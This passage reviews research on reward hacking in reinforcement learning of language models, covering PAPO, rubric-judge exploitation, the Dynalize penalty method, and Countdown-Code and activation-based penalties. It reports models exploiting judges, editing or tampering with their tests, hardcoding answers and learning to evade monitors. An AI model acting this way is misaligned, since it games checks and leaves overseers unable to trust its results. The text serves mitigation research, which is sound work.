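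PAPO uses a judge model to grade the reasoning in correct responses as 0, 0.5 or 1. It standardises these grades among the correct responses only and adds them to the usual correctness advantage. The grades don't affect the advantage of incorrect responses, and a group with only correct responses can still provide a training signal.

On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, PAPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's best score from 46.3% to 51.3%. It improved the average over six benchmarks on all five models tested. Multiplying correctness by the reasoning grade, which is an ordinary gate, reached only 46.7%. When the judge's grade was the only reward, accuracy rose to 44.0% by step 300. Responses then became much longer, and accuracy eventually fell to 2.4% while the judge's grades approached a perfect 1.

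In Leng and colleagues' tests, PAPO had the lowest mathematics score of the seven existing methods on every model. They used it with a length reward in place of a reasoning grade, which may explain the contrast with these gains. Tan and colleagues found length a poor substitute too. When they rewarded length among correct responses, accuracy peaked at 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%, while the matching run with reasoning grades ended at 49.7%. Random grades also did worse than training on correctness alone.

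Whether a second reward should rank correct answers depends on what it measures. Human annotators agreed with Tan and colleagues' judge on 94.6% of the correct responses they checked, which suggests that its grades contained information about reasoning. Both versions of CONCUR would discard those grades, because the primary reward in mathematics is either 0 or 1. Gwak and Ritter also saw a benefit from ranking responses with the same answer. Two scores based on the model's own token probabilities each improved average accuracy by about two percentage points, although the ranked responses matched the majority answer and were not necessarily correct.

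### Other ways to give the main task priority

Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, argue that a gate discards useful differences among failed responses. Their method, which they also call PAPO, adds the two advantages when they have the same sign. When the signs differ, the combined advantage is

primary × [1 − tanh(α × |auxiliary| / |primary|)],

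where α is the auxiliary weight. The tanh function stays below 1, so the auxiliary reward can shrink the primary advantage almost to zero but can't reverse it. With a primary advantage of −0.5 and an auxiliary advantage of +2, a plain sum gives +1.5, while this formula gives a tiny negative number when α is 1.

In their mathematics experiments on Qwen3-8B, average accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 50.9% for GDPO and 53.4% before training. The share of responses within the length limit also rose, from 56.7% before training to 87.6%. They didn't compare these results with training on correctness alone. The formula also offers no protection when the primary advantage is zero. Length still determines the ranking when every answer is correct, and short answers get a positive advantage when every answer is wrong. The second case is the one that lets guessing take over in the two-reward model of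 GRPO.

Bai and colleagues, whose gate Leng and colleagues adopted, tried to improve how the gated rewards combine. Their method limits the influence of outlying scores and removes correlations between rewards, so that two rewards measuring the same thing don't count twice. They used it to train LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Meituan. Its WritingBench score rose from 83.2% to 87.6%, while its score on the 2024 AIME contest fell from 86.3% to 85.7%. On a smaller model, instruction following improved from 72.6% to 83.6%, but the score on a creative-writing test fell from 30.1% to 21.5%. These results show that gated training can work on a large commercial model, but not how much the gate contributed, because Bai and colleagues report no run without it.

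### When the primary reward is a judge's score

A gate protects the true reward only to the extent that the primary reward measures it accurately. In mathematics, comparing an answer with a known solution is fairly reliable. In writing, the primary reward comes from a judge model that assesses whether a response meets a list of criteria, called a *rubric*, and the model being trained can learn to exploit that judge.

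Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions using rewards from one judge. Three stronger models then checked the same responses against the same rubrics. When the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two tested, all three checkers rejected 39% of the policy's newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. The judge often gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, or for points the response never stated.

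The model also got worse on a separate medical benchmark. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its improvement. With a stronger training judge, the score kept rising and the share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 21%.

But a better judge can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, models that compared responses without a rubric preferred the untrained policy to the one trained with the stronger judge on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy had learned to mention everything on the rubric, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that training had made its responses more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant.

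*Checking the Checkers* also describes a case that looks like relocation. Judges that didn't reason before scoring could be exploited at every size tested. Training with reasoning judges instead produced a policy whose responses also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. The policy won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test scored by an AI judge, but a high score from a second judge doesn't prove that the writing is better.

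Researchers can measure the damage exactly only when they know the right judgement for every response. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes such a test. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained against deliberately faulty checkers while an exact checker scored every response. Training against one of the faulty checkers gave a lower true reward than training on the exact score in every replication, and another faulty checker did even more harm.

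Leng and colleagues' writing results suggest that their rubric was also incomplete. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the run without gated rewards earned about the same primary reward in training as CONCUR, but both judges scored its writing about 12 points lower. The length reward, the reward model's score, or both apparently measured something that the rubric missed.

This creates a risk for the order rule. Suppose the judge gives a padded response a high score because it touches on every criterion. The length reward and the reward model's score might both be higher for a better response with a lower rubric score, but CONCUR would remove this disagreement with the judge. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes the auxiliary rewards follow the judge. In their experiments, the order rule still improved writing on all three models, even under the second judge, so any harm from this was smaller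 than the benefit.

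## Penalties for exploits found during training

A developer can penalise a feature only after noticing it. Gates, constraints and length penalties all start from rewards chosen before training, and the policy can exploit whatever those rewards leave out. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynalize, a method that adds penalties as training goes on. A language model reads the policy's responses, looks for flaws that the reward model seems to score highly, and writes a penalty for each.

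### How Dynalize works

The researchers, most of them at the health company Sword Health, tried two tasks. In one, the policy writes a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model learned from the judgements of clinical psychologists. In the other, the policy writes short stories, and the reward model learned from readers' preferences. In both tasks the reward for a response is

reward model's score − λ × number of active penalties that the response triggers,

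with λ set to 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 between two scores means that people should pick the higher-scored response 62% of the time. One penalty therefore cancels a mild preference of the reward model, but not a strong one.

The list of penalties changes as follows:

1. Every five training steps, a large model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 of the 512 responses in the previous batch, two from each of 16 prompts. It sees their scores and which of them beat their group's average.
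2. It looks for flaws in the higher-scoring responses, because training already discourages the others. A proposed penalty needs evidence from at least two prompts.
3. A second check discards any proposal that repeats an active penalty. At most one new penalty joins the list per round.
4. A smaller model, the judge, checks every training response against the whole list.
5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses trigger it.

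The first three steps run in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for them. Baldo and colleagues also used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. That division could otherwise cancel the size of a penalty, as it does with small weights.

### The life of one penalty

When the researchers trained the counselling policy on the reward model alone, the share of replies starting with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Starting one reply that way is harmless, but a patient would soon notice a counsellor who did it most of the time.

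Under Dynalize, the share grew in the same way at first. At step 47, GLM 5.2 added a penalty called "Conversational filler before question" for replies that open with phrases such as "Nice" or "Okay, so". Suppose the reward model gives 1.3 to a reply that opens with "Okay, so" and 1.1 to the same reply without it. Before step 47, training would favour the first version. With the penalty, that version would score only 0.8, so training would favour the second.

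The habit became much less common but never disappeared, and its penalty stayed on the list until training ended. The judge may have missed some cases, or the reward model may sometimes have scored the filler more than 0.5 higher. Two other common habits also persisted at low rates: asking several questions at once, and telling patients what they had realised before they said so themselves.

Rarer habits, such as putting dashes between nearly every clause, disappeared within a few steps, and their penalties were removed from the list. A removed penalty may have to be restored. In the story task, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25, later removed, and added again at step 45.

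The list tended to grow because penalties for common habits stayed on it while GLM 5.2 kept adding new ones. Over 200 steps it added 20 for counselling and 15 for stories. Some of the new penalties repeat others, which the second check missed. Five of the counselling penalties cover nearly the same fault, explaining at length why a technique works or a symptom matters. A reply that triggers two of them while both are active loses 0.5 for each.

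By the end of training on the reward model alone, almost all of the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The closest penalty on Dynalize's list is for raising the stakes to cosmic extremes. The policy's reasoning had also become repetitive, although the reward model never scored it. The share of reasoning that named the Reddit forum from which the prompts came rose from 1% to 59%.

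### Quality on outside benchmarks

Baldo and colleagues measured quality with two benchmarks that were not used in the reward. In MindEval, one AI model plays a patient over ten turns, and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6 on each of five criteria. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, an AI judge scores 96 stories from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Counselling, reward model only | Counselling, Dynalize | Stories, reward model only | Stories, Dynalize |
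|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Benchmark, average late in training | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Benchmark, final step | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Reward model's score, late in training | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising after the benchmark score had begun to fall. Dynalize ended with a lower reward-model score but better results on both benchmarks.

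Early stopping at the best checkpoint from the run without penalties would have achieved about two thirds of this late improvement in counselling and three fifths in stories. Dynalize still beat that checkpoint by 0.15 points in counselling and 1.9 in stories. Its results also slipped after their peak, so it slowed the decline without fully stopping it.

The largest gain in counselling, from 2.52 to 3.66, was on the criterion that marks down repeated phrases and formulaic structure, which is close to what the penalties target. Scores on the other four criteria, which cover areas such as clinical accuracy and ethical conduct, rose by 0.29 on average, so the improvement wasn't only in style. However, that average was only 0.10 higher than at the best checkpoint of the run without penalties.

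GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the two benchmarks, so its judgements may have favoured a policy trained to avoid what it penalises. To check this, the researchers had two other models rate the same counselling conversations. Dynalize's late lead was 0.45 under GLM 5.2 and 0.46 and 0.64 under the other two. The story results are weaker evidence because GLM 5.2 was their only judge.

### Mitigation or a series of relocations?

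If the benchmarks track the true reward, Dynalize mitigated the hacking, because quality ended higher than without the penalties. But the policy probably did replace some exploits with others. GLM 5.2 was still adding penalties at step 187 in counselling and step 180 in stories, and several of the late counselling penalties were for habits that were rare when it found them. Most likely, the policy kept finding new exploits, but these did less damage than the ones they replaced.

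A count of penalised behaviours supports this. The researchers checked counselling replies from both final policies against all 20 penalties. Over 90% of the replies from the policy trained without penalties triggered at least one, with an average of more than four per reply. The average was below two with Dynalize. The average without penalties had almost tripled during training, so it must have started at around one and a half. Dynalize therefore seems to have kept the count from rising much, and may not have reduced it. The overlapping penalties inflate the count for both policies.

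This comparison also favours Dynalize. All 20 penalties describe behaviours that GLM 5.2 identified during the Dynalize run and that training then discouraged. The comparison did not count behaviours outside that list. In one example that Baldo and colleagues print, the Dynalize policy's reply opens with "Got it." One reply can't establish a pattern, but if many replies opened this way, one stock opening would have replaced another. In a fairer test, people who had never seen the list would look for repeated patterns in both sets of replies. MindEval's criterion for formulaic language partly serves this purpose, because it doesn't depend on the list.

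### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

Reward models might miss repetition only because they score one reply at a time. Baldo and colleagues therefore had the policy write up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply given the earlier ones, and the policy's reward was the average score. Reward hacking still occurred. With the reward model alone, the MindEval score rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. With Dynalize, the MindEval score stayed high. Some of the 13 penalties from this run were familiar, including those for stacked questions and for offering the patient a menu of options.

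They also tried to repair the reward model itself. From the training responses they built about 15,000 new pairs, in which the preferred reply scored high and triggered no penalty and the rejected reply triggered at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so examples and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the original. A policy trained on the new model still improved at first and then got worse.

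GLM 5.2 then wrote 15 penalties for the new run, and Baldo and colleagues describe most of them as different from the original ones. Many of the original penalties were for padding, whereas the new list includes one for replies that are far too short, such as the single word "Night." Presumably the new pairs had taught the reward model to favour short replies. This shift is the clearest sign of relocation in the study. Some of the old faults remained, as at least six of the 15 penalties closely match earlier ones, and one has the same title.

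In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found similar problems in five other high-quality reward models. Biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. Retraining may still be worthwhile, but a developer can't assume that the next policy will find nothing to exploit.

### Penalising a model that edits its tests

Counselling has no answer key, so nobody can say exactly which replies are exploits. Exploits are much easier to identify in some coding environments. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives a file for its answer and a file containing the test, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. A response that earns the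 proxy reward but not the true reward is a hack.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained their models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, and those few examples had a large effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model didn't learn to cheat when it went straight into reinforcement learning, but it ended up cheating more than 96% of the time when it was trained on the solutions first.

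The researchers then penalised cheating during reinforcement learning. A genuine solution earned 1, a hack earned 1 − p, and a failure earned 0, with p at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Cheating fell below 20%, larger penalties worked better, and the true reward kept improving. Telling the model in the prompt not to tamper with the test also suppressed cheating but damaged performance on the puzzles. The true reward settled near 40% with the milder wording and fell to zero with the stricter wording.

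It is a little surprising that the penalty worked so well, because even at p = 0.75 a hack earns more than an honest failure. If one response in a group cheats and the others all fail, GRPO cancels p, as it does small weights, and reinforces the cheat as strongly as it would without the penalty (ignoring any small formatting reward). The penalty discourages cheating only when the group's average reward is above 1 − p, which requires some genuine solutions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct presumably solved enough puzzles for this, but the same penalty might fail on harder ones.

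Khalifa and colleagues also tested the model on two programming benchmarks outside its training. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, they measured the share that an AI monitor classed as cheating. Without a penalty, the share was 0.38 on HumanEval and 0.14 on LeetCodeDataset. Increasing the penalty lowered these shares to 0.15 and 0.03. On HumanEval, the model mostly cheated by hardcoding the answers to the visible tests, whereas the penalty had targeted changes to the puzzle or its test. Penalizing one kind of cheating therefore reduced another kind, which is evidence against relocation. But the HumanEval share remained above the 0.03 measured before any of this training.

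Removing cheating examples from the data before any training worked better on the puzzles. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any remedy. Filtering requires a reliable check on each example, but only once, on a fixed dataset. It can't help a model that discovers cheating by itself, as two of the eight models did when they went straight into reinforcement learning. A developer could reasonably use both remedies.

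### A penalty based on internal activations

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, look for cheating in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They wrote 80 pairs of similar sentences, one describing gaming a measure and the other describing doing the job properly. For example, one sentence might describe a support worker who closes tickets without fixing anything, and the other a support worker who fixes the underlying problem. They averaged the difference in activations between the two sentences across 60 pairs to get a direction, and used the other 20 pairs to check it. A response gets a high *shortcut score* if its activations point strongly in that direction.

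The researchers tested this on programming problems where the model could rewrite the function that tested its code. They standardised the shortcut scores within each group to get a value z for each response. If z is above zero, the more effective version of their method changes the reward to

reward × (1 − α × σ(z)),

where σ is the logistic function, which lies between 0.5 and 1 for positive z. A response that passes the tests earns 3.5. With z = 1, this becomes 0.94 if α is 1 and −1.62 if α is 2. At α = 2, every response with an above-average shortcut score loses its entire reward or worse, which probably explains why cheating by Phi-4-mini fell from 84.0% to 24.9% between those two settings. The formula has the same effect on a correct solution that happens to have an above-average score, even when no response in the group cheats.

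The table shows results with α = 2. Wu and Tang measured cheating with editable tests and accuracy with protected tests.

| Training | Phi-4-mini, cheating (%) | Phi-4-mini, accuracy (%) | Llama-3.2-3B, cheating (%) | Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests open, no penalty | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Tests open, penalty from an AI judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Tests open, activation penalty | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
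| Tests protected, no penalty | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

The activation penalty reduced cheating and recovered much of the lost accuracy, so it counts as mitigation. It did only modestly better than the AI judge, and the researchers chose α using results for Phi-4-mini, which may make that model's results look better than they should. Protecting the tests worked much better than either penalty. Wu and Tang acknowledge that protecting tests is usually simpler too, and they present their open tests as a way to study hacking, not as a typical setup.

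Wu and Tang's experiments also show that cheating depends on how hard the problems are to solve. Both models first tried to rewrite the tests and mostly failed, then turned to solving the problems, and went back to cheating when they solved too few. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to cheating. This fits Li and colleagues' two-reward model, in which training favors the easier reward because attempts at the harder one often fail.

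### Why the detector has to be reliable

A simple calculation shows how much a penalty depends on the detector behind it. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1, that a cheat always passes, and that an honest attempt passes with probability ρ. The detector catches a share d of the cheats, and each one caught loses P points. Cheating then earns 1 − dP on average and honest work earns ρ, so honest work pays better only if

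dP > 1 − ρ.

A harsher penalty can make up for missed cheats only if the detector rarely flags correct solutions. On a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, a penalty of 1 works only if the detector catches more than 90% of cheats. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to 45%, but each false alarm then takes away more reward. If the detector wrongly flags half of the correct solutions, a penalty of 2 reduces their average reward to zero, so training no longer rewards the model for solving the problem.

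This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are random. According to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors when the monitors' errors follow a pattern. Earlier work cited by Khalifa and colleagues found that penalising reasoning flagged by a monitor can also hide misbehaviour without ending it.

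In *Countdown-Code*, hacks are easy to detect because they always change the puzzle or its test, and a program can find the change by comparing files. Dynalize has no such check and depends on GLM 5.2 to recognise a pattern in 32 responses. A new penalty requires examples from at least two prompts. If 10% of responses share a flaw, regardless of the prompt, the sample has about an 84% chance of containing enough examples, but if only 1% share it, the chance is about 4%. A missed flaw may be found in a later round, but it will usually have spread before Dynalize can act on it. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent an exploit that has not yet appeared in the policy's responses.
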